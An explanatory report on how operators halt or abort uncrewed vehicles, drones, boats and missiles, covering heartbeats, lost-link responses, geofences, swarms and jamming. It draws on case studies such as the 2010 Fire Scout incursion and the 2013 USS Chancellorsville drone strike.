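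The guide is advisory, so a programme can depart from it if it documents its reasons and the appropriate authority accepts the risk. The recommendation that operators be able to abort applies only "if appropriate and feasible". That exception is reasonable for an underwater drone out of radio contact, but a contractor short of time could also use it as an excuse to leave out the abort function.

A separate abort path also has drawbacks. A second radio adds weight and gives an intruder another way in, which is why the guide also warns designers to keep unauthorised people from sending the abort. A simple relay cannot detect the vehicle's surroundings, so it will cut the engine even on a railway crossing, whereas the autonomy software might have picked a better place to stop.

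Designers can get some of the benefits of both a controlled stop and a power cut by combining them. The stop command tells the software to halt in a controlled way, and a timer outside the software starts at the same moment. A truck moving at 10 metres per second and braking at 4 metres per second squared needs 2.5 seconds and about 12.5 metres to stop. If the timer always cuts the power after four seconds, working software has enough time to finish the stop, and the truck still loses power if the software has frozen.

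A separate program can also trigger the stop without waiting for a person. The guide cites an industry standard for uncrewed aircraft in which a simple safety monitor checks the complex flight software and switches control to a basic recovery program if the aircraft is about to exceed its limits. The monitor is small and predictable, so engineers can test it thoroughly, which is harder to do with the flight software. Like a rule that halts a boat at the edge of its area, the monitor covers only dangers that somebody foresaw.

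### Flight termination

A missile or large drone that goes astray can leave the test range quickly, and it can't safely stop in midair. American ranges may therefore require a flight termination system, which deliberately ends the flight. The Range Commanders Council, through which US test ranges agree on common practices, covers the design of these systems in its standard 319.

A flight termination system has its own antennas, receivers and batteries, so it can act even if the flight computer is dead or the aircraft has lost electrical power. Most of the components come in pairs, and either set can do the job alone. Crews check the receivers before launch and monitor the strength of the command signal during the flight, because if the link failed unnoticed, they would be unable to send the command when they needed it.

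The range safety officer, or an equivalent flight controller, sends two commands in order. "Arm" readies the termination system (on some rockets it also shuts down the engines), and "terminate" activates it. A stray signal is unlikely to imitate both in the right order. A factory emergency stop takes a single push because a needless stop there loses a few minutes of production, whereas a needless termination destroys the aircraft. The extra command adds a short delay in an emergency, which the range accepts in exchange for fewer accidental losses.

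The range and the programme also choose the fail-safe settings before the flight, which determine what the system does by itself if it loses its command signal or its battery runs low. Setting it to terminate the flight protects people on the ground, but a faulty radio can then bring down an aircraft that is otherwise working. The right choice depends on what lies below and how far the aircraft could travel with no one able to stop it.

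On a rocket, termination usually means using explosives to cut open the fuel tanks or motor casing. A drone may only need to shut off its engine, move its control surfaces to force it down, or open a parachute. In each case the aim is to bring the vehicle down soon and in a predictable place. The officer watches a continuously updated estimate of where the vehicle would hit the ground and compares it with lines drawn around the areas to be protected. Waiting too long can be as dangerous as not acting, because after a delay of a few seconds, wreckage that would have landed in empty sea may land on a town.

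Standard 319 sets a reliability goal of 99.9%, with 95% statistical confidence. Proving that by trial alone would take about 3,000 successful terminations in a row (0.999^2,995 ≈ 0.05). No programme could run that many trials, so engineers test the components hard, analyse how they could fail and duplicate them. The goal covers only the equipment, not how reliably a person will decide to destroy an expensive aircraft.

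### What counts as safe

A Department of Defense guide defines a safe state as one in which the system poses an acceptable level of risk for its mode of operation and environment. An armed weapon isn't safe in a storage depot, for example, but the guide counts "weapons armed" as a safe state ("except to the enemy") while the system engages a target.

A ground vehicle is the easiest system to halt because it can brake, and spring-applied brakes will hold it on a slope without power. But a truck that halts in the middle of a convoy obstructs the truck behind, and a heavy vehicle that brakes hard on a bend can skid or roll over.

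A boat with its engine idling still drifts. In a two-knot current it moves about 200 feet a minute, or a third of a nautical mile in ten minutes. Holding its position takes power and working navigation, so a stationary boat is more like a category 2 stop than a machine with its brakes on. Other vessels then have to avoid it, as they did when more than a dozen US Navy drone boats idled off California in May 2025. In an example from the 2021 guide, a steering cable snapped on an uncrewed craft, which correctly entered its preset safe state and spun in circles until it ran out of fuel. The guide suggests that a remote shut-off switch could have given the crew another option.

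An aircraft in flight cannot simply stop. A fixed-wing drone can circle away from people, but only until its fuel runs low, so somebody has to decide what it does next. A helicopter or multirotor drone can hover, with the same limit, or land if the ground beneath it is clear. The guide describes a drone that lost propulsion and tried to glide to a recovery point its operators had chosen in advance. It also recommends that the operator be able to name alternative recovery points before or during a flight, because a point that was safe earlier may later have people on it, such as a rescue party.

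Stopping a munition means dealing with its explosive as well as its movement. The guide lists several possible responses to an abort command, including disabling the system, rendering it safe, sterilising it and destroying it. Sterilising a munition permanently prevents it from detonating as designed but leaves the explosive inside. There are fewer options for a missile in flight. If it can't be disarmed, its controllers may be able to divert it to empty water or destroy it in the air. According to the guide, self-destruction should not damage neighbouring systems or leave unexploded ordnance behind, and the operator should get an alert beforehand.

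An explosive drone boat needs two safe states at once, with the hull under control and the charge disarmed. The definition of an unmanned system in the Department of Defense's 2007 guidance covered only machines designed to return or be recoverable and specifically excluded missiles, so a boat built to blow itself up would seem to fall outside that definition. The 2021 edition calls for safe recovery only "if recovery is intended", which allows for machines that are not meant to be recovered.

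Both editions tell people to treat an uncrewed system as unsafe until they have verified that it is in a safe state. This rule matters most to whoever has to retrieve it. A silent engine doesn't prove that the system is safe; in June 2025, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the crewed boat towing it. A useful check would confirm separately that the engine cannot start, that the charge is disarmed and that nobody else still has control.

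### The research boat on Lake Erie

A machine can be dangerous even when it is nearly stationary and in the mode its operator selected, as a civilian accident shows. On the evening of 10 August 2024, a motorboat on Lake Erie ran into a small uncrewed research boat that was holding its position. The research boat, a SeaTrac SP-48, belonged to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US weather and ocean science agency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, released its findings on 27 October 2026.

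*NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the boat was in a mode called "adapted hold". It drifted freely and returned to preset waypoints whenever it strayed beyond a 150-foot radius. According to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety*, the remote pilot was supervising from home with the boat's navigation cameras switched off. Only about a foot of hull showed above the water, in waves of about three feet.

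A 45-foot motorboat hit the research boat at about 20 knots. The impact threw the man at the motorboat's wheel to the deck, but he managed to pull back the throttles and escaped with minor injuries. The research boat was stuck in one of the motorboat's propeller units, and NOAA (2024) recorded that the two vessels came ashore still joined. The research boat, worth about $186,000, was a total loss, and repairs to the motorboat cost an estimated $100,000.

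Investigators found that the man had little chance of seeing the research boat. His radar, chart plotter and AIS, a system that broadcasts and displays ships' positions, were off, as the rules allowed for a vessel of that size. The Maritime Executive reported that AIS would have revealed the research boat, but Schuler reported that the radar and AIS typical of recreational boats in the area were unlikely to detect it. Either way, the research boat had no horn to warn him and no software that could assess nearby traffic and steer it out of the way. The NTSB concluded that monitoring in hold mode had been inadequate and that the boat had no proper lookout.

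A stop button would not have helped here, because the boat was already holding position, as a cautious operator might order after a scare. It needed somebody watching, a way to warn the motorboat, or the ability to move out of the way. Hold mode was routine for this boat, not an emergency response, and a low research craft is harder to see than many naval drones. Still, an operator who has just halted a drone boat faces the same temptation to turn to another screen. The NTSB recommended that NOAA match its remote monitoring to each vessel's autonomy, surroundings and mode of operation. In an exercise, that would mean assigning a lookout to a halted boat until somebody recovers it or gets it under way again.

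### A pilot aboard as the stop

Some uncrewed aircraft fly their early trials with a person in the cockpit who can switch off the autonomy and take the controls. This safety pilot shortens the six-step chain because one person notices the danger, decides, has the authority and acts, with no radio link in between. The pilot can also fly the aircraft home and land it, which provides a safe state the aircraft lacks by itself.

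Like any other stop, this arrangement may not work if his controls pass through the software that has failed. It also puts a person in danger, and it is unsuitable for a small drone or an explosive boat.

The best-known example is the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force uses for research. In September 2023 AI software flew it in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within about 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A with a switch to disconnect the AI. DARPA, which ran the programme with the Air Force, said the pilots did not need to use the switch during the dogfights.

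Airbus has made a similar claim for a slower aircraft, the MQ-72C, an autonomous cargo version of the Army's Lakota helicopter. The aircraft made five demonstration flights at Huntsville Executive Airport in Alabama, according to TechRadar's *'Autonomously commanded from up to 70 miles away'*. It hovered, flew complex turns and airport traffic patterns, and rerouted itself around a no-fly zone that appeared mid-flight. Jaysen Yochim, who directs the programme at Airbus, said the safety pilot aboard never needed to take control.

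These statements are some evidence of how the software behaved. A safety pilot has a strong reason to step in, because he will be in the crash if he doesn't. If a trained pilot left the controls alone, the software probably did nothing on those flights that alarmed him, which is a demanding standard for a close-range dogfight.

But five flights are very few. Even if a pilot needed to take over on 45% of such flights, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of five in a row without a takeover (0.55^5). The X-62A programme reported 21 test flights in all, but DARPA's statement covers only the dogfights. Even if it covered all 21, the true takeover rate could still be about 13% by the same measure. Both calculations generously treat the flights as independent and alike, although engineers repeatedly changed the X-62A's software between flights and each new version could fly somewhat differently.

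Whether a takeover was "needed" is also a judgment. A pilot might have missed a problem that resolved itself, or had his hand on the switch three times without pressing it, and neither would count as a takeover. Yochim also works for the manufacturer, which hopes to sell the helicopter to the Army.

A flight without a takeover also does not show how quickly the software releases control, or whether the aircraft is in a flyable attitude when it does. Test crews can find out by taking over on purpose, at safe heights and at moments the software's developers did not choose. They would then have to repeat these tests with the remote stop before removing the pilot, because the pilot's record in the cockpit does not show that someone 70 miles away would see the same danger or have a working link to act on it.

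## What the machine does when it cannot hear its operator

Hills, swell, distance or jamming can block a stop command sent by radio, and the machine cannot distinguish a blocked command from one that was never sent. Designers therefore make the machine act when messages stop arriving.

### Heartbeats and timeouts

The machine usually detects a lost link with a heartbeat, a short message that the control station sends at regular intervals. Each valid heartbeat restarts a timer on the machine. If the timer reaches a set limit, the timeout, the machine treats the link as lost and begins a response that its crew loaded before launch. The wireless stop on a driverless truck works this way, since its relay stays closed only while "run" messages keep coming.

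Suppose a drone boat travels at 22 knots, or 11.3 metres per second, and expects one heartbeat a second. Each heartbeat has a 10% chance of going missing, independently of the others. With a timeout of *n* seconds, the boat stops needlessly whenever *n* heartbeats in a row go missing, which happens about 3,600 × 0.9 × 0.1^*n* times an hour. (The 0.9 is there because each run of losses follows a message that got through.)

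| Timeout | Needless stops | Distance before the boat reacts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | about 32 an hour | 23 m |
| 3 seconds | about 3 an hour | 34 m |
| 5 seconds | about one in 31 hours | 57 m |
| 10 seconds | practically none | 113 m |
| 60 seconds | practically none | 680 m |

Heartbeats are lost in clusters in practice, so a five-second timeout can be too short. If swell hides the antenna for eight seconds at a time, ten times an hour, the timeout halts the boat ten times an hour. A crew tired of restarting it may well set the timeout to a minute. Then, if the steering jams just as the link fails, the boat runs on for more than a third of a nautical mile before it reacts. These figures are invented. A crew can measure the real gaps by recording heartbeats on a harmless run, then set the timeout just above the longest ordinary gap. The boat can also respond in stages, slowing after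 three seconds and halting after ten, because a needless slowdown does little harm.

Heartbeats can keep arriving when nobody is in control. If the radio generates them, they continue after the operator's console has frozen or the operator has left the room. Generating them in the console, or making the operator hold down a switch, catches more of these failures but causes more needless stops. The machine should also send heartbeats back so that the operator knows when the link is lost.

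The length of dropout that operators can tolerate depends on what they need the data link for. Breaking Defense (2011) reported a dispute over the MQ-8B Fire Scout, a US Navy helicopter drone. A Pentagon tester had counted a five-hour mission as incomplete if the data link dropped out for five minutes, and the admiral in charge of the programme rejected that standard. His objection was reasonable for surveillance, since five minutes is less than 2% of the flight. But five minutes is a long time for anyone trying to stop the aircraft, because a Fire Scout that went astray in 2010 covered roughly four to six miles every five minutes.

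### Choosing the response before launch

Staying put is often the best response to a lost link in an exercise. While the crew tries to restore the link, the machine halts, hovers or circles inside the cleared area of the range. Staying put is riskier in combat, where a circling drone is an easy target and the enemy may capture a halted vehicle.

Military aircraft more often return to base, where a short-range radio may regain contact. Planners have to choose the route and height carefully because the direct route may cross other traffic. In combat, a returning aircraft can also lead an enemy to its launch site. Landing immediately suits a small drone over an empty range, but not one over a crowd or enemy troops.

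Some procedures combine several responses. The digital-rights group EFF published a US military procedure for the Shadow, a fixed-wing reconnaissance drone. If communications fail, the Shadow goes to a "Lost-Link Holding and Ditch Point" and waits there. If communications don't return, the operator directs it to a recovery point and lands it, which requires some channel to the aircraft that still works. If the people in the ground station and the chase plane can't talk to each other, all operations end and the Shadow returns home.

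Ending the flight on loss of signal suits a missile on a test range, for the same reasons as commanded termination. In combat it would let a jammer bring down every drone in reach. Continuing the mission has the opposite merits. It denies the enemy any benefit from jamming, but in an exercise it leaves people no way to stop a machine that is heading for them. (There are exceptions even in exercises. An underwater vehicle is out of radio contact for most of its dive, and it would never finish a survey if it surfaced at every silence.)

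The same machine may therefore need one setting for exercises and another for combat. If a crew leaves the combat setting on during an exercise, the machine will carry on when the link fails. An enemy could stop a machine sent to war on its exercise setting by breaking the link. Before launch, the crew should read the setting from the machine itself, because the written plan may be out of date.

### The Fire Scout that flew towards Washington

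On 2 August 2010, a Fire Scout was on a routine test flight from the naval air station at Patuxent River, Maryland. Ground operators lost contact with it about 75 minutes after takeoff, FlightGlobal (2010) reported. Navy engineers had programmed the aircraft to return to base if contact was lost, but it veered northwest instead.

An unmanned Navy helicopter flew 23 miles into restricted airspace around Washington, according to a statement by Navy Captain Tim Dunigan quoted in The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010). Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* reports that it was at 2,000 feet in the outer ring of the restricted zone, with no reported conflicts with crewed aircraft. In NBC4 Washington's *Rogue Navy Aircraft Entered Restricted Air Space*, a Navy spokesman said it was about 40 miles from the city.

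Accounts differ on how long operators took to regain control. SpaceWar, a defence news site, reported 20 minutes, while ASIS International's *The Trouble with UAVs* (2011) gives roughly 30. The two figures may be measured from different moments, and either implies a plausible speed for the aircraft.

After the automatic response failed, the operators switched to another ground control station, which restored the link. They then commanded the helicopter to land at Webster Field, part of the same base.

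Meanwhile the aircraft's transponder was broadcasting the code for lost communications, and Navy controllers kept the civil aviation authorities informed. Admiral James Winnefeld, who led the joint US-Canadian air defence command, said he could either let the drone "run out of gas and hopefully crash in a farmer's field" or shoot it down, which he did not want to do over a populated area. According to SpaceWar, his command was about to scramble F-16s when contact returned. In an operation over Afghanistan, ground crews never regained control of a Reaper drone, and a crewed US fighter had to shoot it down before it crossed the border.

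The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that let the Fire Scout depart from its programmed procedures. The Register adds that a command apparently reached the aircraft just as it was about to begin its lost-link routine, and that the aircraft then abandoned the routine. Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition, because the outcome depends on which of two nearly simultaneous events the software handles first. One way it could happen is as follows:

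1. The link weakens and the timer runs out.
2. The flight software begins to switch from "mission" to "return to base".
3. A last command gets through, and the software takes it as a sign that the link is working and cancels the return.
4. The link fails completely, but nothing restarts the timer, so the aircraft keeps its current heading.

The Navy did not publicly explain the fault in this detail, so these steps are a reconstruction. Switching off the radio in a test would not reveal such a fault. Engineers would have to send commands just as the timer expires, and repeat the test with an intermittent link. One remedy is to let only a specific "resume control" command end the lost-link routine, and to restart the timer whenever that command arrives.

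The Navy grounded its Fire Scouts. It planned to resume flights on 20 September and to move them to Yuma, Arizona, according to Military Periscope's *Fire Scout UAVs Ready To Return To Flight* (2010). The U.S. Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* on the programme, dated the end of 2010, lists "command override capability" among the helicopter's features. Its executive summary omits the August flight and reports no significant software issues, although it mentions another software build to correct deficiencies from flight testing.

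### Limits that the machine enforces itself

A geographic limit, or geofence, is a boundary that the crew loads before launch. Onboard software compares the machine's position with the boundary and, as the machine approaches it, halts the machine, turns it back or ends its flight. This works without a radio link to the operator.

The software has to act before the machine reaches the boundary. If a drone flying straight at the boundary at 50 metres per second turns away with 30 degrees of bank, its turn radius is v²/(g tan 30°), or about 440 metres. If it takes two seconds to react and its position may be wrong by 50 metres, it has to begin the turn about 590 metres inside the boundary. At twice the speed, the radius quadruples and the margin grows to about two kilometres, which may be more than a small range has room for.

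A geofence works only if the machine has an accurate position. A jammer that blocks the command link may block satellite navigation too, so designers have to decide what the machine does when it loses its position. A single fault can also affect both the boundary check and the rest of the flight software. A separate device with its own receiver might have detected the stray Fire Scout after a mile or two, but cutting the engine there could have dropped the helicopter on a house.

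Some rockets carry an autonomous flight safety system, which can end a flight without any signal from a person. Range staff load boundaries and rules before launch. In flight, the system uses its own sensors to track the predicted point of impact, as a range safety officer would. It ends the flight if that point crosses a boundary or if it goes too long without good position data. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket first flew with such a system in control of flight termination in February 2017.

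These systems react faster than a person and don't depend on a command link. But no one on the ground can update them when a ship sails under the flight path. Even when such a system activates correctly, the danger may not end at once. On a civilian test flight of SpaceX's Starship in April 2023, the automatic system fired its explosive charges, but the tumbling rocket held together for about 40 more seconds.

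### A Swedish drone with a pilot in reserve

In January 2026 a small drone over a snow-covered Swedish test range found several objects and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. The flight was part of BAE Systems Bofors' Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition (ALMA) programme, and a Swedish company, Scaleout Systems, supplied the AI. People set the limits of the mission and pressed a button to start it. A pilot stood by with a continuous connection but never intervened. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission under 320.

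The trial is decent evidence that the onboard software could find, choose and attack a target without help from the ground. It is much weaker evidence about use without a link, because the connection stayed up and any lost-link response the drone had was never triggered. Neither account describes an attempt to call off the attack, so it is unclear whether the pilot could have stopped the drone after it chose its target. The connection was presumably one reason the organisers were willing to fly an armed drone this way.

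Scaleout makes a bolder claim in its own *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), which describes a flight at Karlskoga with "no operator in the loop, no network connection". Tom's Hardware treats this as a separate test, and Scaleout lists different targets for it (a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle). Later in the article, the company claims only that no operator was in the loop "during target pursuit". Scaleout does not explain how anyone would have halted the drone.

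Some features of Scaleout's design would make a late stop more important. If the drone loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and keeps searching. If a higher-ranked target appears, it can switch to that target without the operator's approval. An operator who had approved an attack on the radar vehicle and then lost the link would not know that the drone had switched targets.

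Tom's Hardware reports that the company also tested a lost connection in a demonstration for the Swedish Air Force, in which engineers degraded and then cut the connection to a computer in an Uppsala laboratory. The computer kept detecting objects at full speed and sent its backlog when the connection returned. This supports the claim that detection continues without a connection, but a laboratory test can't show whether an aircraft would break off its flight.

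In a more useful trial, testers would fit the drone with an inert munition and cut its normal link during the search, after it had chosen a target, and on the final approach. Observers would record whether the drone broke off, how far it flew and where it ended up. The pilot would keep a second radio that the testers did not interfere with.

### Stopping a swarm

A swarm is a group of machines that divide a task among themselves. In the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026), a soldier describes a trial on Salisbury Plain, in England, in which operators launched up to six drones at a time and software split the search area among them. *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*, published by Inside Unmanned Systems, reports that on 13 January 2026 one operator at a military range in Florida sent three armed drones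 against three targets at once. Auterion, which made the software, said that the operator assigned objectives and authorised lethal force, while the software handled navigation, formation and final guidance.

No published results from a 2025 or 2026 exercise or experiment appear to show how long a stop command took to reach a whole swarm, or how many of its drones stopped. A broadcast is less likely to reach every drone in a larger swarm. For example, if a single broadcast has a 99% chance of reaching each drone, independently of the others, it has a 94% chance of reaching every drone in a group of six, 82% in a group of twenty and 37% in a group of a hundred (0.99^100).

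A drone behind a ridge will miss the stop command even if it is sent three times. Repetition nearly solves the problem only when the losses are independent. Neighbouring drones can relay the command over the ridge, but this takes longer and gives an intruder a way to spread false commands. The heartbeat also has to originate at the control station, because if drones accept one another's messages as proof of a working link, the group can keep flying after losing its operator.

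The way drones share ordinary data may not suit stop commands. Scaleout's software sends detections to other drones when a link is available and stores them for later when it isn't. That delay is fine for map data, but a stored stop command could arrive after the strike or halt a drone on its next mission. Stop commands therefore need priority over other traffic and an expiry time.

Swarm software may also undermine a stop command by giving the halted drone's task to another drone. Designers want a swarm to finish its task even after losing members, and Scaleout names handing targets from one drone to another as a next step. If an operator halts one of three drones because somebody is standing near its target, software that treats the halted drone as lost may send another to the same place. The stop command therefore has to cancel the task for the whole group.

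A safe state is also harder to plan for a group of drones. Twenty drones that all return to one landing point may collide on the way, so planners have to give them separate heights and arrival times. The operator also needs a count of the drones that have halted, because seventeen may have done so while nobody knows where the other three are.

### When jamming blocks the stop

Fortune (2025) reported that Russian jammers have sent drones off course or brought them down in the war in Ukraine. Andreas Hellander argues in an interview with TechRadar that resilience comes from designing for disconnection; he runs Scaleout, which sells software for that purpose. Jamming is one reason to move decisions on board, and CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* also cites operators' fatigue and stress. But jamming creates the hardest conflict,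 because autonomy is most useful when a radio command to stop is least likely to arrive.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to score an operator's ability to abort a cyber weapon. An abort that is always available to a designated operator earns 1, one that depends on a channel that may be unavailable earns 0.5, and no abort earns 0. On that scale, the ALMA drone might have earned 1 on the test range and 0.5 or less under jamming, with the same software. The values are illustrative, and the scheme was not designed for aircraft. Averaging can hide a weak override. A weapon with perfect marks for everything else and 0.6 for override still scores 0.88 overall, just above one of the paper's thresholds (0.875), so the paper also requires each score to be checked separately.

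The main proposed reply is to set limits on time, area and targets before launch, which Directive 3000.09 already partly does. Supporters can point out that nobody can recall a fired artillery shell either. They can also cite precedents such as Israel's Harpy, which has been in service since the 1990s and can find and attack radar transmitters whose locations were unknown at launch.

The comparison with a shell is good for a short flight at a known target. It weakens as the search grows longer and wider, because the commander knows less about what the weapon will find. Each limit has its own gap:

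- **Time.** At the 20 metres per second that Scaleout gives for its drone, a five-minute limit still allows six kilometres of flight, and a civilian can walk into the area in less time than that.
- **Area.** The boundary depends on navigation that the enemy may also be jamming, and it does nothing for people inside it.
- **Targets.** Recognition can fail. Scaleout admits that heavy fog challenged its detection models, and that camouflage or new types of target degrade them. An exercise adds a special difficulty, since the friendly vehicles nearby may be the very type the drone is looking for.

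A stricter approach is to require the drone to get new permission shortly before it strikes, and to break off if none arrives. This protects people better than any of the three limits, but it lets an enemy who can jam the link prevent every attack, which a commander in combat may find unacceptable.

In an exercise, a drone that halts when it loses contact usually only spoils the run. Planners can also do what an enemy would not, which is to jam the mission link but leave a separate stop link clear, much as the US Air Force forbids its mock enemies to jam safety frequencies. The crew still learns how the drone performs without guidance, and the range safety officer can still halt it. A badly adjusted jammer might interfere with the stop link too, so the drone should also halt whenever it loses that link, even if everything else is working.

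## How much time an operator has

Even with a working stop link, a machine keeps moving while somebody notices the danger, decides to act and sends the command. The distance it covers before it halts is:

distance = speed × (time to notice + time to decide + link delay + time for the machine to respond) + stopping distance

The machine travels at full speed until the brakes or throttle take effect. The stopping distance is how far it travels after that. Under steady braking, this is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a is the deceleration. Doubling the speed therefore doubles the distance travelled during the delays before braking and quadruples the stopping distance.

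### Three machines

If the operator is alert and already watching the right screen, a halt might take five seconds: two to notice the problem, two to decide, half a second for the link and half a second for the machine to respond.

In 5 seconds, a slow ground vehicle moving at 5 metres per second (18 km/h) covers 25 metres. It then needs another 3 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared. A drone boat at 22 knots covers 57 metres in the same time, and needs another 64 to stop if it slows at 1 metre per second squared.

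A jet target drone at 515 knots, or 265 metres per second, covers 1,325 metres during the same delay. It can't stop, so it has to turn away. In a 60-degree bank, its turn radius is about 4.1 kilometres, by the formula used for a geofence. If it is heading straight at a ship when the turn begins, it travels one turn radius towards the ship before it has turned 90 degrees.

People may also be moving towards the machine, and the operator may have its position slightly wrong. The table allows for somebody walking at 1.5 metres per second with a position error of 5 metres, a fishing boat at 10 knots with an error of 10 metres, and a ship at 15 knots with an error of 100 metres. The last column repeats the calculation for an operator who takes 15 seconds longer.

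| Machine | Travel during the delay | Travel while stopping or turning | Allowance for people's movement and position error | Minimum separation | With a 20-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground vehicle | 25 m | 3 m | 14 m | 42 m | 140 m |
| Drone boat | 57 m | 64 m | 94 m | 215 m | 460 m |
| Jet target drone | 1,325 m | 4,130 m | 330 m | 5.8 km | 9.9 km |

These figures use assumed values, which a crew should replace with measurements from its own machine, but the proportions are still useful. Delay accounts for nearly all of the ground vehicle's travel, so a quicker operator or a better screen would shorten it a great deal. With an alert operator, the turn accounts for about three quarters of the jet's travel, and reacting faster does not shorten the turn.

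The jet doesn't have to turn through 90 degrees to miss a ship. Passing 200 metres to one side takes only about 1.3 kilometres of turning, or 2.6 kilometres including the delay. But the assumed position error would use up half of those 200 metres.

Five seconds may also be very optimistic. During combat operations over the Red Sea in December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the investigation's finding that, after the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire "for almost five minutes". By then, a voice on the radio had said "Stop shooting at us." In five minutes, the drone boat would travel 3.4 kilometres and the target drone about 80 kilometres. Nobody should plan every exercise around the worst confusion of a war, but two seconds to decide is realistic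 only if the person deciding has the authority to act and believes the warning.

### The drone that hit USS Chancellorsville

On 16 November 2013 the guided-missile cruiser USS Chancellorsville was off Point Mugu, California, with about 300 people aboard. It was one of two Navy ships in a radar-tracking exercise, according to The Maritime Executive's *Drone Crashes Into U.S. Navy Ship During Training*. *Target Drone Crashes Into Navy Cruiser* (2013) reported that the exercise was part of the trials that qualify a ship's combat system.

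A team ashore launched a BQM-74E target drone, a jet with a top speed of 515 knots at sea level, straight at a ship. The ship was supposed to track the drone as if it were an enemy missile, and the team was supposed to turn it away before it reached the ship.

USNI News published the Navy's investigation report, dated 28 March 2014. The Navy Matters blog post *Chancellorsville Drone Strike Accident* (2019) and the blog's readers quote many of the report's findings. Those quotations and the press coverage give the following sequence. The two times marked "about" are calculations that assume the drone was flying at top speed.

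| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Earlier that day | The drone control system fails or behaves abnormally several times. The team launches anyway. |
| Final approach | The team orders the drone to turn away, and it flies on. The ship's close-in gun recommends firing, and nobody gives the order. |
| About 13:13:46 | The drone is two nautical miles from the ship. |
| About 13:13:53 | The drone is one nautical mile from the ship. |
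| 13:14:00 | The drone hits the ship. |
| 13:14:17 | The range's test conductor calls "Rogue Drone". |

The call was effectively more than 17 seconds late, because a warning has to leave time to act. If the ship needed five seconds to authorise fire and five more to hit the drone a mile out, the call would have had to come 34 seconds earlier, by 13:13:43.

### What the range team knew

The team controlled the drone through consoles running Windows-based software. Investigators found that somebody had configured the system incorrectly, which flooded its network with messages and made it unstable. Its radio frequencies were also crowded and prone to interference. A clogged network can delay position reports as well as commands, so the consoles may have shown an outdated position for the drone. The quotations in Navy Matters don't establish whether that happened.

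The team knew that the control system had malfunctioned several times that day and that the drone was due to turn at a planned point, and both facts should have made it suspicious. But the team did not tell the ship about the faults, according to NBC San Diego's *Human Error Contributed to Drone Crash Into Navy Ship*. If the captain had known about them, he could have refused the run or alerted his gun crew.

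Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, wrote that nearly everyone involved thought a collision extremely unlikely. In his view, this "false confidence" made people slower to recognise the problem and to act on it. Overtrust therefore lengthens the first two delays in the formula.

### Why the ship did not defend itself

The Chancellorsville carried a Close-In Weapon System (CIWS), an automatic gun for destroying missiles at short range. According to the investigation, the gun's operator received a "recommend fire" alert and announced it aloud in the combat information centre, the room from which officers fight the ship, but did not pass it over the internal communications net. An early post, Information Dissemination's *USS Chancellorsville new details tell a different story*, said instead that the gun had apparently fired at the drone and failed to stop it.

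Under the ship's procedures, only the captain, the tactical action officer and the air warfare coordinator could authorise the gun to engage. The air warfare coordinator heard the alert but did not act on it. At top speed the drone needed seven seconds to cover the last nautical mile, so the alert, the decision and the order to the gun had to fit into roughly that time.

The officers had reason to hesitate because, on earlier runs, a drone's track on the radar display would "coast", or keep moving towards the ship after the drone had turned away. A retired systems engineer who commented on Navy Matters explained that tracking software does this when it loses a target, by projecting the target's last course for a while. He had not worked on this ship's radar. Whatever the cause, a drone that had turned away could look for several seconds as if it were still approaching. If a track coasted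 for five seconds, a real threat would travel 1.3 kilometres before anybody could tell that it had not turned.

The exercise script had no step for checking whether the drone was still inbound after the planned turn, and no procedure for engaging a drone with the gun. A simple rule could have covered both gaps. The ship would treat the drone as hostile unless the range team confirmed the turn within three seconds of the planned moment. A missing confirmation would then trigger the defence, much as a missing heartbeat signal halts a drone boat.

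The report also mentions a "widespread belief in the Fleet" that hitting a BQM-74 within two nautical miles would shower the ship with fragments, and recommends a technical study of the actual risk. Because the gun has a short range, the belief applied to nearly any shot it was likely to fire. The officers would have had to weigh the risk of fragments against the risk that a drone that had always turned before would not turn this time.

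### Damage and blame

The drone tore a three-foot hole in the hull and started a fire. One sailor, Gentry, made sure five contractors were safe and fought the flames with carbon dioxide bottles, according to Navy Times' *Cruiser sailors awarded for heroism after drone strike* (2015). Two sailors suffered minor burns. Repairs took about six months and cost $30 million. The Navy later decorated five of the crew, according to the U.S. Navy's *Chancellorsville Sailors Awarded Medals for Heroism and Bravery Following 2013 Drone Strike* (2015).

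NBC San Diego reported that the Navy named equipment malfunctions as the main cause. Harris also blamed people on both sides. He questioned whether the control team could continue to serve the fleet's ships adequately and wrote that the captain had not used "the full range of tools available to him".

The Navy took administrative action against four people, all from the ship: the tactical action officer, the anti-air warfare coordinator, the combat system coordinator and the captain, Andrew Hesser. Hesser stayed in command until his tour ended, according to an Associated Press report carried by Claims Journal.

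Accounts conflict over who should have raised the alarm. NBC San Diego says that personnel aboard the ship failed to issue a "rogue drone" alert, but in the passage quoted on the blog Navy Matters, the range's test conductor made that call. The quotation is better evidence because it gives a time and a speaker. One reader of the blog argued that the range was entirely at fault because a ship on a training range does not fire without clearance. But investigators concluded that the captain had both the obligation and the means to defend his ship.

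Their conclusion is a fair statement of a captain's duty, but it is less convincing as a plan for preventing the next accident. Officers would have to overcome a misleading display, an incomplete script and a fear of fragments within seconds, when the people ashore could have cancelled the launch without hurrying.
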